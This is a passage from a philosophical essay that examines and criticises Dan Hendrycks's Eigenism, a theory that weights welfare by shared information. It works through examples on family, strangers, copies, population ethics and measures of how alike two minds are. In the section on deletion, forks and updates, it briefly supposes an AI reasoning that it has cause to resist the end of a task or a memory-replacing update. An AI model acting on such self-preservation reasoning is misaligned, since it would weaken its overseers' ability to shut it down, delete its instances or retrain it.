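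Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, so it isn't quite a measure of likeness either. A political rival who reliably takes the opposite side from the agent on every question carries full information about the agent's opinions, because anyone who knows the rival's opinions can work out the agent's. A biographer who knows the agent's values without sharing any of them is in the same position. Hendrycks says that a child may carry forward a parent's values and that a close friend may know one's mind, and he counts both as ways the pattern extends into other people. Those are different relations, and someone who thinks that only the first gives a reason for special concern would need a different measure.

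### Weights over time

To evaluate a whole future, the agent adds up the weighted welfare at each moment from now on:

U_i = ∫ Σ_j s_ij(t) x_j(t) dt

The weights change with time because carriers forget, learn, die and are born. If each generation of pupils keeps 80 percent of what its teachers pass on, about 11 percent remains after ten generations. Hendrycks uses this kind of loss to argue against strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our choices because so many people may live then. He argues that people a million years from now will carry so little of our pattern that we have much weaker duties to their world than the strong ones we have to our grandchildren's.

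If each generation learns about the pattern only from the one before, information theory proves that later generations can't hold more information about it, but not that they must hold less, as this argument requires. A computer that checks its files for errors, for example, can preserve them almost perfectly. Hendrycks also urges people to archive their writings, relationship histories and biological records so that later communities could restore them. The better those archives work, the less the weights decay, which weakens his answer to longtermism.

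The same integral measures how bad a death is for the person who dies, by comparing the total if they live with the total if they die. If all three people in the 10-bit example have 5 units of welfare a year, the weighted sum is 5 while the agent lives. The agent's death destroys 4 bits, and the friend and the stranger hold the rest, with new weights of 0.45 and 0.15. The sum is now 3, so the death lowers it by 2 units a year. This is less than the 3.25 units that the agent's own welfare had contributed, because the survivors' weights rise when they no longer share credit with the agent for the information they hold. Hendrycks accepts the general point, noting that the harm is much greater for someone who leaves no descendants to carry the pattern forward.

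He doesn't discuss what happens when the survivors are happier. Suppose the agent has 2 units a year, the friend 10 and the stranger 5. The sum is 4.3 while the agent lives and 5.25 after it dies. So by its own values the agent should welcome its death, even though its life is worth living and nobody else gains anything if it dies. The same problem arose when the fission patient split her concern between her twins, and it arises for any rule that redistributes a fixed total of concern among survivors.

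Changes within a life also alter the weights. Hendrycks distinguishes growth from self-betrayal. In growth, someone gives up part of the pattern for a large gain in welfare and remains largely the same. In self-betrayal, someone trades away their deepest values for money or comfort, and the rewards go to a near-stranger. But the formula doesn't account for whether the old values were good, so Brink's objection about the neo-Nazi who could become tolerant applies to it. Hendrycks could reply that the man's welfare would rise enough to make up for the lost connectedness, but that depends on how much happier tolerance would make him.

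### What the theory leaves open

Entropy measures unpredictability, but not everything unpredictable is part of who someone is. Scrambling an AI's memory with random noise could raise its entropy while destroying everything recognisable about it. In an appendix, Hendrycks therefore suggests replacing entropy with effective complexity, a measure devised by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd. Effective complexity is the length of the description needed for a pattern's regularities, leaving out random detail. A carrier's weight becomes its Shapley share of the regularities it has in common with the pattern, divided by the effective complexity of the whole pattern.

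Replacing Shannon's mutual information with effective complexity also changes how much the chance duplicate on a distant planet counts. Mutual information measures statistical dependence, and two minds that formed independently have none, even if they match in every detail, so the duplicate counts for nothing. Effective complexity comes from algorithmic information theory, which is defined on individual objects. A single description would serve for both minds, so the duplicate counts for a great deal. Parfit and Brink would have reason to prefer the first result, and anyone who values resemblance for its own sake would have reason to prefer the second. The algorithmic version is also harder to apply, because no general procedure can compute the shortest description of an object.

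Hendrycks leaves open whether the pattern includes every property of an agent or only its psychological content. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues that both options are bad. If every property counts, people have slightly more reason to care about those who share their eye colour or have a similarly shaped oesophagus. Hendrycks replies that common characteristics such as race provide only negligible reasons, and his critic answers that they should provide none.

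Hendrycks's reply works only for common traits. If a billion people share a trait, each gets a billionth of the credit for it, but people who share a rare trait each get far more. Suppose an agent's pattern contains a billion bits, and one of them records a genetic quirk that the agent shares with only one stranger. That bit alone gives the stranger a weight of 5 in 10 billion, about 800 times Hendrycks's estimate for an ordinary foreign stranger. Few people would think an unusual gene justifies that much extra concern.

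Restricting the pattern to psychological content would exclude the gene, but the critic doubts that anyone can draw the boundary in a principled way. The critic also objects that the restricted theory would give a white person a little more reason to care about others with white skin if some psychological process produced white skin, but not otherwise. Vague boundaries are a common problem in philosophy, and this one may be tolerable. The objection about skin is more troubling, because it suggests that even some psychological information has nothing to do with why we care about people.

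Hendrycks also suggests that an agent might care more about relieving suffering than about adding to happiness. He would replace each x_j with a concave function f(x_j), so that an extra unit of welfare counts for more when someone has little. A parameter p controls the curvature and could be higher for irreplaceable carriers. At p = 1 the function is a logarithm, which drops towards negative infinity as welfare approaches zero, and Hendrycks says that this gives an irreplaceable person something like an absolute right not to be sacrificed. But he changes ln(x) to ln(x + 1) to handle negative welfare, and the new function is 0 when x is 0. This removes the infinite penalty at zero, so enough small gains elsewhere could again outweigh someone's death.

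### The estimates

Another appendix estimates the weights for a representative person. Hendrycks built three models and presents the results of one, which starts from evidence of shared life, such as conversations, time in the same household, joint projects and a common culture. The model scales each source by the amount of exposure, reduces it for forgetting, and gives more credit to private or rare experiences than to generic ones. It then divides the credit among the carriers with an approximate Shapley rule. The last column below gives the person's weight on herself divided by each carrier's weight, which is how much the carrier would have to gain to match one unit for her.

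| Carrier | Weight of each | Units that match 1 unit for oneself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self | 0.577 | 1 |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 6.2 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 6.8 |
| Companion AI | 0.070 | 8.2 |
| Parent | 0.026 | 22 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 29 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 150 |
| Colleague | 0.0026 | 220 |
| Acquaintance | 0.00011 | 5,200 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 in a trillion | 77 billion |
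| Foreign stranger | 6.3 in 10 trillion | 920 billion |

Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative. The hours of exposure and rates of forgetting are informed guesses, the model adds up the parts of an identity, and someone with several children or no spouse would have a different table. He claims, however, that the general shape matches everyday moral intuition. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the other two models takes the ranking of some carriers as an input. The other divides a lifetime's attention among the people who were present.

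The models mostly measure shared time and experience, and none measures mutual information directly. A stranger who thinks exactly as the person does would therefore get the same weight as any other stranger. In practice, the table is closer to Brink's causal connectedness than to any measure of how alike two minds are.

The companion AI has built up a long private history with the person, and Hendrycks assumes for the example that it is sentient. If it isn't, its weight is zero, and the other carriers' weights rise by a total of 0.070 because all the weights must add up to 1. So finding out whether a machine has welfare would change how much a person's relatives count to her.

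Hendrycks's critic says that on this view you matter about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger and 1.2 quadrillion times as much as a chicken or fish, whereas the June version of the paper implies about 920 billion and 6.1 quadrillion. The critic was probably using another draft, since he refers to a "Central (c)" column that the June table doesn't have. The Center for AI Safety had already described the paper in its newsletter in May, and its *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) links to a separate copy on the project's website.

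The critic objects that one person's enjoyment of a meal shouldn't matter more than feeding everyone in India, and this objection applies to both sets of figures. If each of India's about 1.4 billion people gains as much from a meal as that one person does, their meals together count for less than 1 percent of hers under either ratio.

Better data could not change this result much, because conservation limits the weights. Suppose the person keeps 0.577 for herself and gives all the rest to the world's 8.1 billion strangers, leaving nothing for her family. Each stranger would get only about one eleven-billionth of her own weight. In Kaarel's charity example, an agent votes for the aid tax only if its weight on others is above roughly one in a billion, so this person would vote against it.

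### Family and strangers

Hendrycks argues that Eigenism explains why parents may favour their own children. In his example, a parent at a burning building can save either her child or two strangers. A utilitarian who counts all welfare equally must call saving the child a mistake, while an egoist can approve only because losing the child would make the parent unhappy. Under Eigenism, the parent may save the child because the child's own welfare matters greatly to her. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay against utilitarian influence in AI companies, also recommends Eigenism as a formal theory that tracks commonsense morality.

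The order of the weights fits common sense, but their sizes don't. All the strangers in the world have a combined weight of about 0.007, a twelfth of the child's. If everyone has the same amount of welfare at stake, these weights imply that the parent should save her child rather than every stranger alive. They also imply that she should refuse to die for the child. Suppose she has 45 good years left and the child has 75, with each year worth one unit. If the weights stay fixed, her years count for about 26 and the child's for about 6. Yet many parents would die for their child without hesitation, and few of us would think them mistaken.

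The second claim is that Eigenism limits what morality can demand. Utilitarianism seems to require people to give until they are nearly poor themselves, because a stranger's good counts as much as their own. Hendrycks says that his discount prevents this but still gives strangers some weight, so a small sacrifice can be worth making to prevent a catastrophe for someone in one's community. The table supports this for an acquaintance, since an hour of help that saves an acquaintance 40 years of good life is easily worth it. But to save a foreign stranger the same 40 years, a person should, under Eigenism, give up at most about a thousandth of a second of her own life.

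Hendrycks offers other reasons to treat strangers well. Communities enforce norms through praise and blame, people who break them lose standing and feel guilty, and everyone benefits from living where others restrain themselves. He says our reasons not to harm people are therefore stronger than our reasons to help them. These social reasons appeal to personal advantage, like the shopkeeper's interest in loyal customers. They depend on the agent's own welfare, and on her family's where the benefits reach them, but almost not at all on the strangers' welfare.

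A fixed weight also limits the duty to help strangers in an odd way. The critic points out that if each act of help burdens the helper equally and benefits a stranger equally, the theory requires either all of these acts or none. Most people think we should help sometimes and may then stop.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank while believing she was writing a great novel or spending time with friends. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life. This is a problem for hedonism, the view that welfare consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain, because the machine could provide more pleasure than ordinary life.

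Hendrycks's explanation changes the weight given to the woman's welfare in the tank, but not the amount of welfare. In the tank, she loses touch with the projects and relationships that made her who she was. Her pattern soon diverges from the pattern of the woman who chose, so her pleasure counts for less in the choice. Suppose ordinary life would bring 40 units of welfare at an average weight of 0.5, and the machine 70 at 0.2. Ordinary life then counts for 20 and the machine for 14, so she should refuse. He gives similar explanations of our unease about drug addiction and of why a rational AI wouldn't want to rewire itself for constant pleasure.

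The critic replies that the experience machine is an objection to hedonism, not an unsolved puzzle. Anyone who thinks that welfare also includes things like real friendship and achievement can say that the woman in the tank has less welfare. In the notation used here, x is lower, so there is no need to reduce s as well.

The critic's reply is correct but limited. Hendrycks's sum works with any theory of welfare, and under most alternatives to hedonism his explanation is unnecessary. Hedonists can't say that the woman in the tank has less welfare, but they could still use Eigenism to explain why she shouldn't plug in. So the reply shows that the machine gives most people no reason to adopt Eigenism, but it doesn't show that Hendrycks's explanation is wrong.

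The critic's two counterexamples are stronger objections. In one, someone plugs a baby into a machine that keeps its mental life much as it is. Growing up would change the baby enormously, so the machine preserves more of its pattern than an ordinary childhood would. Eigenism could therefore favour the machine even if the baby would be less happy in it. In the other, a woman is about to emigrate. She will have real friends and achievements abroad, but her life will be very different. The machine would instead simulate the life she has now. If the move would bring 40 units at a weight of 0.4 and the machine 25 at 0.8, the weighted totals are 16 and 20, so Eigenism implies that she should plug in.

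Hendrycks says that the main problem with the machine is divergence from one's earlier self and its relationships, more than simulation itself. That doesn't help with the emigrant, who leaves her old friends behind in either case. The machine also seems bad for the baby, who has no projects or long-standing friendships to abandon. In both cases, we are troubled by the lack of contact with real people and real events, which concerns how good the life is for the person living it.

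His account fits a different case better. Suppose a woman of fifty learns that she has lived in such a machine since birth, and that the people she loves are part of the simulation. If she leaves, she will lose almost everything she remembers and cares about. Eigenism gives her a reason to stay, and many people would probably give that reason some weight, even if they wouldn't plug in themselves.

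## Copies, redundancy and added people

An exact copy of an agent has the same memories and values as the agent, acquired from the same past. The copy should therefore count for as much as the agent, whether resemblance or causal connectedness is what matters. Hendrycks's formula gives the copy and the agent equal weight, but the weights always add up to 1, so some of the copy's weight is taken from other people's.

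Suppose the agent in the 10-bit example makes one copy of itself. The 4 bits that only the agent held now have two carriers each, the 3 bits it shared with only the friend have three, and the 3 bits it shared with both the friend and the stranger have four. The agent and the copy each get 4/2 + 3/3 + 3/4 = 3.75 bits of credit, the friend gets 1.75 and the stranger gets 0.75. The last column below shows the same calculation for 999 copies.

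| Carrier | Weight with no copy | With one copy | With 999 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.0010 |
| Agent and copies together | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.9991 |
| Friend | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.0006 |
| Stranger | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.0003 |

With one copy, the friend and the stranger each lose a fair part of their weight, though neither has changed. With 999 copies, the friend hardly counts in any choice that affects all the instances. But in a choice between the friend and one instance, the friend counts for more than before, because the ratio of the friend's weight to the instance's rises from 0.38 to 0.60.

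Whether the agent should want a copy depends on how its welfare compares with other people's. If the agent and its copy would each have 4 units while the friend and the stranger have 8, the copy lowers the weighted sum from 5.4 to 5.0, even though the copy would have a good life and nobody would be worse off. If the agent and its copy would each have 8 units while the others have 4, the copy raises the sum from 6.6 to 7.0.

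### Deletion, forks and updates

Hendrycks's case for the redundancy penalty is strongest for software. Suppose nobody else holds any of the pattern of the AI that shuts down 999 of its thousand instances after a task. Each instance then has a weight of 1/1000. If each has 5 units of welfare, the weighted sum is 5, and it stays at 5 after the deletion because the survivor's weight rises to 1. Hendrycks calls such deletions "much closer to closing browser tabs" than to killing a thousand people, since nothing unique disappears. If the AI counted every instance in full, the sum would fall from 5,000 to 5, and the AI would have a strong reason to resist the end of the task.

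Copies that do any work soon stop being identical. Suppose that instances A and B start with the same 10 bits and each then acquires 10 bits of its own, so that A's weight on B falls to 0.25. If someone deletes B, A gets all the credit for the shared bits, and its weight on itself rises from 0.75 to 1. A's sum stays the same if the two were equally well off, but B's sum falls by half, because A holds only 10 of the 20 bits in B's pattern.

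Whether deleting B destroys anything unique depends on whose pattern we ask about. The original AI, planning the task before it split, would not have objected to deleting B, because both instances keep all 10 bits of the pattern it had then. It could therefore schedule a deletion that B will later have good reason to resist. After only 1 bit of new experience, B would lose just an eleventh of its pattern, so the comparison with browser tabs works best for short tasks.

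Hendrycks treats an update that preserves an AI's memories as growth, and one that destroys them as death by replacement. Suppose an AI has 10 bits and 5 units of welfare. A successor that keeps 9 of the bits and has 10 units of welfare counts for 9 units, which is more than 5, so the AI should welcome the change. A successor that keeps only 1 bit would need 50 units to match the current 5. New abilities don't lower the successor's weight, because the formula measures only how much of the old pattern survives.

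A stored backup holds the whole pattern but has no welfare while it isn't running. If it counted as a carrier, it would take half the credit, so an AI would halve its own sum by saving a backup. Hendrycks's rule that an AI without sentience gets no weight would exclude the backup, which would then matter only because someone might run it later.

### Copies in pain

The same arithmetic gives a disturbing result when the copies suffer. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* describes a case in which Bob is being tortured and someone creates a million copies of him in the same state. If Bob has a welfare of −100 and a weight of s, he contributes −100s to the sum. The copies share his weight with him, so together they all still contribute −100s. By this reckoning, creating one unique person in mild discomfort would be worse than creating ten billion more Bobs in agony.

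The calculation is exact only if nobody else holds Bob's part of the pattern. If others hold it too, the copies also take credit from them. In the 10-bit example, if torturers make copies of the friend, the combined weight of the friend and the copies rises from 0.25 toward a limit of 0.6, which is the friend's raw overlap with the agent. At −100 units each, the first million copies lower the group's contribution from −25 to almost −60, and a second million changes it by less than 0.0001. The first few copies therefore make the total worse, but this hardly weakens the objection, since the last victim suffers as much as the first.

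Hendrycks's optional curve for giving priority to severe suffering doesn't help. It makes each victim's agony count for more, but the victims still share a fixed total weight.

When an AI loses 999 of its instances, we may care mainly about whether its memories and projects continue, and one surviving instance is enough for that. Torture is different because we care about how much pain there is. The penalty suits the concern about continuity, but Hendrycks applies it to all welfare.

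### One experience or two

A defender of the penalty could reply that a million identical Bobs have only one pain between them. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, uses "Unification" for the view that two brains in exactly the same conscious state share one stream of experience, and "Duplication" for the view that they have two. If Unification is true, copying Bob adds no pain, so the total of x stays the same and nobody needs to reduce s. If Duplication is true, the penalty discounts real pain.

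Bostrom defends Duplication. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. Unification would also make your experience depend on events in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop two minutes later, when it enters a state that another brain has already been in.

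His remaining argument concerns evidence. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, some astronomers will measure the wrong temperature for the radiation left over from the Big Bang. We can still trust our measurement, because far more observers get the right reading than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted as one, correct readings would no longer far outnumber mistaken ones.

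Counting experiences is harder than these cases suggest. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on copper wires. An engineer inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, which splits the machine into two that run the same program. The signals don't change, but each half could now respond separately to a different input, and Bostrom concludes that a second stream of experience begins at this point. He also argues that unreliable components can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. If every stream counts in full, the insulation doubles the experience's weight in the sum. Under the redundancy penalty the sum stays the same, which some people will find more sensible.

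Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the intuition behind the penalty with a choice. A hundred identical simulations of our world run in step on separate computers, and their operators have nearly run out of money. They can keep one simulation and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1 in 100 chance of keeping them all and a 99 in 100 chance of losing them all. Both options save one simulation on average, so a utilitarian who counts each copy in full is indifferent. Dai would choose to save one for certain, and guesses that most people would too. Under the redundancy penalty, saving one for certain is worth a hundred times as much as the gamble.

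The preference is weak evidence for the penalty, though. As a commenter pointed out, someone who is 99 percent sure that the survival of one copy has no special value should still choose it, because they lose nothing by doing so. A better test would vary the odds. Someone who counts every copy in full should take the gamble at any chance of winning above 1 in 100, while someone who accepts the full penalty should refuse even at 99 in 100. A person who would switch in between thinks that extra copies have some value, but less than the first.

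One commenter did not share the intuition and preferred the gamble, because everyone would then live or die together. Another suggested that people choose the safe option out of self-interest, since they want someone just like themselves to survive, and that an impartial judge would be indifferent. Hendrycks can accept this explanation, because he is describing what an agent has reason to want from its own standpoint. But if he does, the example gives impartial judges no reason to adopt the penalty.

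Another commenter proposed a rule for copies that have begun to diverge. If any difference at all made a copy a separate person, trivial changes would matter too much. If an extra mind counted in proportion to the information needed to describe it, given the minds that already exist, only extreme eccentrics would count as complete people. He suggested that the value a second mind adds should rise with its distance from the first and then stop rising at a cutoff:

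v = min(D, 1)

where D is the distance between the minds, on a scale that puts the cutoff at 1. A slightly altered copy at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.3 of a person, and any two ordinary people are far enough apart to count in full. When others called the cutoff arbitrary, he answered that the value doesn't jump there. He conceded that he would make exceptions for exceedingly unusual minds, but not among humans, because ranking people would gain little in theory and be very dangerous in practice.

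This rule makes a mind more valuable the less it resembles another, which is the reverse of similarity weighting. Hendrycks's formula combines both, giving a carrier more weight for resembling the agent and less for resembling other carriers.

There is also a political argument for dividing weight among copies. If every copy of a digital person had its own vote and claim on others' concern, people could multiply their influence by copying themselves. Making the copies share the original's vote and claim removes that incentive. This is a good reason to limit copies' votes, but it doesn't show that a copy's pain matters less.

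### Infinite duplicates

If the universe is infinite, each of us may have infinitely many duplicates. Hendrycks's critic infers that each person's share of any pattern is then zero, so under Eigenism nobody on Earth matters. He adds that even if there were only one copy of Earth elsewhere, the theory implies that it wouldn't be bad if everyone here died. Bostrom had used a similar argument against Unification, the view that identical experiences are one experience. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do, so if Unification were true, we could never cause or prevent any pain.

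Hendrycks treats the fixed total as an advantage because an infinite population can't make the weighted sum infinite. The critic objects that the same limit leaves nothing for any individual. If these duplicates arose by chance, the objection succeeds only under the version of Hendrycks's formula based on effective complexity, because under the entropy version chance duplicates take no share of the credit.

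Timothy Chan's *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?* offers a different solution. An observer-moment is what a mind experiences at a single moment. Chan's first premise is that observer-moments that feel exactly the same have the same total value however many there are, because nobody feels the same moment many times over. His second premise is that we can change how often a given kind of observer-moment leads to good or bad experiences. Even if every possible experience already exists, we can still make the moments people are having now lead to suffering less often.

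Extra copies can then matter indirectly. Suppose Bob will have two successors, one happy and one in agony. If someone makes eight more copies of the suffering successor, nine of Bob's ten futures are painful instead of one of two. But if all his successors will be in agony anyway, a million more suffering copies can't make his prospects any worse. Chan's premises therefore give the same answer as Hendrycks's formula in the critic's original case.

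### Adding people

Hendrycks also applies the redundancy penalty to communities. A community's pattern includes its laws, shared memories and relationships. He thinks its officials should rank policies by the welfare of the people who carry that pattern, weighted by their shares of it. He uses this to resist what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some vastly larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

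Suppose that a community has N members with welfare x_old, and that M newcomers with welfare x_new join it. Let g be the generic share of its pattern, such as common biology and language, which everyone in both groups holds. At first the N members divide the credit for g among themselves. After the newcomers arrive, N + M people divide it equally. The newcomers together receive g × M/(N + M), and the existing members lose the same amount. So the change in the weighted sum is the weight that moves, times the difference in welfare:

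ΔU = M/(N + M) × g × (x_new − x_old)

If 900 newcomers with 1 unit each join 100 members with 10 units each, and the generic share is 0.2, the weighted sum changes by 0.9 × 0.2 × (1 − 10) = −1.62, from 10 to 8.38. Total welfare rises from 1,000 to 1,900. No number of such newcomers could make the weighted change positive, and the loss approaches 1.8 as their number, M, grows.

Now suppose that the members are miserable, at −10 each, and the 900 newcomers would be slightly less miserable, at −9. The change is 0.9 × 0.2 × (−9 + 10) = +0.18. Creating 900 people whose lives are much worse than nothing counts as an improvement, although total welfare falls from −1,000 to −9,100.

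The critic compares this with average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. The change in average welfare is M/(N + M) × (x_new − x_old), which is Hendrycks's result without g, so his formula applies average utilitarianism to the generic part of a community's pattern. A smaller g shrinks the error about miserable newcomers but never reverses its sign. The newcomers' distinctive memories and talents don't correct it either, since they aren't yet part of the community's pattern. Hendrycks answers that new minds should come to matter by building a history with the people already there.

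The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid because it follows from steps that look harmless. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the first step is that adding people with worthwhile lives can't make an outcome worse, and the second is that making the enlarged population more equal, with a slightly higher average, makes it better. Repeating these steps leads to a huge population with lives barely worth living. Hendrycks has to reject the first step. The critic gives a stronger case, in which everyone already alive also gains. If the 100 members rise from 10 units to 11 and the 900 new people are added at 1, the weighted sum still falls from 10 to 9.2. The critic considers this worse than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

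He also argues that a version of the conclusion returns when the existing population is miserable. With 100 members at −10, adding 10 very happy people at 10 units raises the sum by about 0.36, while adding 10,000 barely happy people at 1 unit raises it by about 2.18, because the larger group takes up a larger share of the weight. This result holds only while the very happy group is small compared with the existing population. In the example, adding 123 very happy people would raise the sum more than adding any number of barely happy ones.

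In Hendrycks's own case, a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living could replace a billion flourishing humans. The critic objects that the Repugnant Conclusion is about which of two worlds is better, whether or not anyone could replace one with the other. Hendrycks deliberately declines to compare the worlds from a standpoint outside both. His argument gives the human community a reason not to make the exchange, but it would give a community of those AIs a similar reason not to let humans replace it, so it can't show that the human world is better.

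### Similarity weighting without the penalty

Because the penalty is optional in Eigenism, someone can reject all these results and still weight others by similarity. If the weight is raw overlap, an exact copy gets a weight of 1, and the friend in the 10-bit example stays at 0.6 however many copies the agent makes. A million copies of Bob in agony are then a million times as bad as one. The 900 newcomers at −9, each with an overlap of 0.2, lower the sum by 1,620, so creating them is clearly wrong.

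But the 900 newcomers at 1 unit now raise the sum by 180, and further additions raise it without limit, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns. Deleting 999 of 1,000 contented AI instances destroys 99.9 percent of the value. An agent with a good life also has reason to fill the world with copies of itself, because each copy counts as much as the agent does and more than any friend.

The penalty can also exist without similarity weighting. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, starts from a problem for theories that count every replica in full. Such theories imply that, with fixed resources, no population is better than one made up entirely of replicas of a few kinds of being. Under the Saturation View, each additional near-duplicate of a life or experience adds less value, and the total approaches a limit, regardless of how much anyone resembles the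 person judging.

Bad experiences also cause problems. A reader commenting at Forethought points out that if suffering saturates as happiness does, and the relevant kinds of bliss and torment are already common enough, it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person can enjoy a sweet. One could let only good experiences saturate and count bad ones in full, so that every victim of torture matters as much as the first. But good lives contain some pain. Suppose each copied person is glad to be alive, with 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain, and their combined pleasure can count for at most 50. Thirteen such lives contain 52 units of pain, so under this theory their existence is worse than nothing.

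## Measuring how alike two minds are

An agent that weights others by raw overlap avoids the redundancy penalty, but it still has to measure how much its mind has in common with theirs. The result depends on whether it compares experiences, thoughts, actions, the algorithms that minds follow or the structure of brains, because two people can be alike in one of these and not in another.

Suppose Ines and Karl choose the same move in each of a hundred chess positions. Ines recognises the positions from books she memorised. Karl, who grew up on another continent and has never met her, works out each move by looking several turns ahead.

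| What to compare | A way to measure it | Ines and Karl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiences | Count the events both have lived through | Almost nothing in common |
| Thoughts | Compare how each mind responds to the same positions | Different, since she remembers and he calculates |
| Actions | Count matching choices | Identical |
| Algorithms | Look for a short program that turns one method into the other | Different |
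| Brain structure | Compare anatomy and wiring | Much alike, as in any two healthy adults |

On this evidence, Karl's welfare counts as much as Ines's own if she weights people by how they act, but no more than any other foreigner's if she weights them by shared experience, which Hendrycks's estimates are mostly based on.

### Counting matching choices

Matching choices are the easiest to count, because we only have to put two agents in the same situations and record what they do. In *Self-Similarity Experiment*, an Othello player did this with himself and his younger self, whom he used as an example of someone very similar to him. He wanted to know how many beings in a large universe might reason enough like him for his choices to be evidence about theirs.

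He picked 240 positions from 20 games he had played against a computer program in September 2015. He left out the openings, which repeated from game to game, and the last few moves, which he could often calculate exactly. In 2020 he looked at each position with the rest of the game hidden and wrote down the move he would now choose, along with every move he found plausible. He skipped 90 positions to save time and 6 because of mistaken clicks, which left 144. He chose the same move as in 2015 in 57 percent of these, and the 2015 move was among his plausible moves in 76 percent.

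Some of these matches mean little, because a player with only one legal move is bound to agree with himself. The positions had between 1 and 20 legal moves, with an average of 9. He therefore devised a score that allows for luck. If p is the probability that a random legal move would count as a hit, a hit scores 1 − p and a miss scores −p. A forced move scores 0, a hit among ten moves scores 0.9, and a miss between two moves scores −0.5. His average score was 0.41 when only his single chosen move counted as a hit, which he called "peculiarity", and 0.52 when any of his plausible moves did, which he called "plausibility".

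Under this rule the average score equals the hit rate minus the average of p. Random play would therefore have hit about 16 percent of the time on the first standard and 24 percent on the second. A player who matched his younger self in every position would have a peculiarity of only 0.84. An agent that used this score as s would give a perfect match less weight than it gives itself, unless it first rescaled the score so that a perfect match counted as 1. Rescaling turns 0.41 into about 0.49.

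The score corrects for random play but not for skill. According to a strong Othello program, the player found a perfect move in 62 percent of the positions in 2015 and in 54 percent in 2020. If these successes were independent, he would have found one both times in about a third of the positions, and his two choices would have matched wherever only one perfect move existed. Two equally skilled strangers would often agree for the same reason. He suggested solving positions from the games of other players at his level as a comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether 57 percent is high.

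His expectations may have raised the match. He was enthusiastic about the theory he was exploring, and he sometimes caught himself preferring the safer move because he remembered being more cautious in 2015. He may also have lowered the match by solving some positions while tired and by looking for the best move even in hopeless positions where his younger self had probably stopped trying.

The idea came from Tobias Baumann, who revisited 25 positions from online chess games he had played a month earlier. He expected to repeat about 80 percent of his moves but repeated only 10 of the 25, or 40 percent. He thought changes of context, such as not being in a real game, were the most plausible explanation. With so few positions, luck could easily shift the result by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

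Each test covers one person playing one game, and a board game reveals little about someone's loyalties, fears or sense of humour. Even a complete match, like the one between Ines and Karl, doesn't show whether two players think alike.

### Comparing internal representations

Researchers can compare the activity inside two systems to find out whether they process things in the same way. They can't just subtract one pattern from the other, because the two may contain different numbers of measurements. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) explains that a layer of an artificial neural network may produce over 1,000 numbers in response to a picture, while electrodes in a monkey's brain may record from only 80 neurons.

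Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing relations between responses. Researchers show both systems the same stimuli, and for each system they calculate how far apart its responses to every pair of stimuli are. They then compare the two tables of distances. Let u_i be the first system's response to stimulus i, and let D^u_ij = |u_i − u_j|² be the squared distance between two of its responses. The second system's responses, v_i, give a table D^v in the same way. In the version that *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses, the score is

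Σ D^u_ij D^v_ij / √( Σ (D^u_ij)² × Σ (D^v_ij)² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of stimuli. Here are four imaginary systems that respond to pictures of a dog, a wolf and a car.

| System | Dog to wolf | Dog to car | Wolf to car | Score against the first system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Third | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.61 |
| Fourth | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.86 |

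The second system doubles every distance but keeps the ratios between them, so it matches the first perfectly. The third treats a dog as more similar to a car than to a wolf. The fourth treats all three as equally different, which shows no understanding of animals, yet it scores 0.86. We therefore can't read the score as the share of a mind that two systems have in common. Many researchers instead use a correlation, which subtracts the average distance first and is undefined for the fourth system.

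Real networks can end up like the fourth system. *Discovering alternative solutions* considers a network with a lot of activity unrelated to its task, and shows that this noise pushes every pair of responses about equally far apart. (The paper concludes that the score then shrinks towards zero as the number of stimuli grows. By its own formula, the score approaches the other system's average distance divided by the root mean square of its distances, which is 0.86 in the example.)

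*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) questions whether a match in representations is evidence of a match in function. It studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. Some solutions leave the internal representations free to vary, and correlations between such networks fluctuated unpredictably whether or not the networks computed the same function. Other solutions allow only one pattern of internal similarities. Comparisons within one of these constrained types were stable, but networks of two different types matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function. Comparing a person with an AI in this way would therefore require a reason to think that similar constraints shape both minds.

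The choice of stimuli also affects how similar two minds appear. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes one technical problem with this choice. A simpler problem is that two people may sort animals identically but disagree completely about what counts as a betrayal.

Incomplete neural recordings would unfairly bias moral weights based on similarity. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) finds that two related measures, canonical correlation analysis and centered kernel alignment, systematically underestimate similarity when researchers record only a few neurons. If researchers recorded thousands of neurons in mice but only a few dozen in octopuses, the octopuses would get a lower weight partly because fewer of their neurons were recorded. The paper's theory of the effect could help correct this bias,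 but uncorrected weights would penalise less studied species.

### Comparing algorithms

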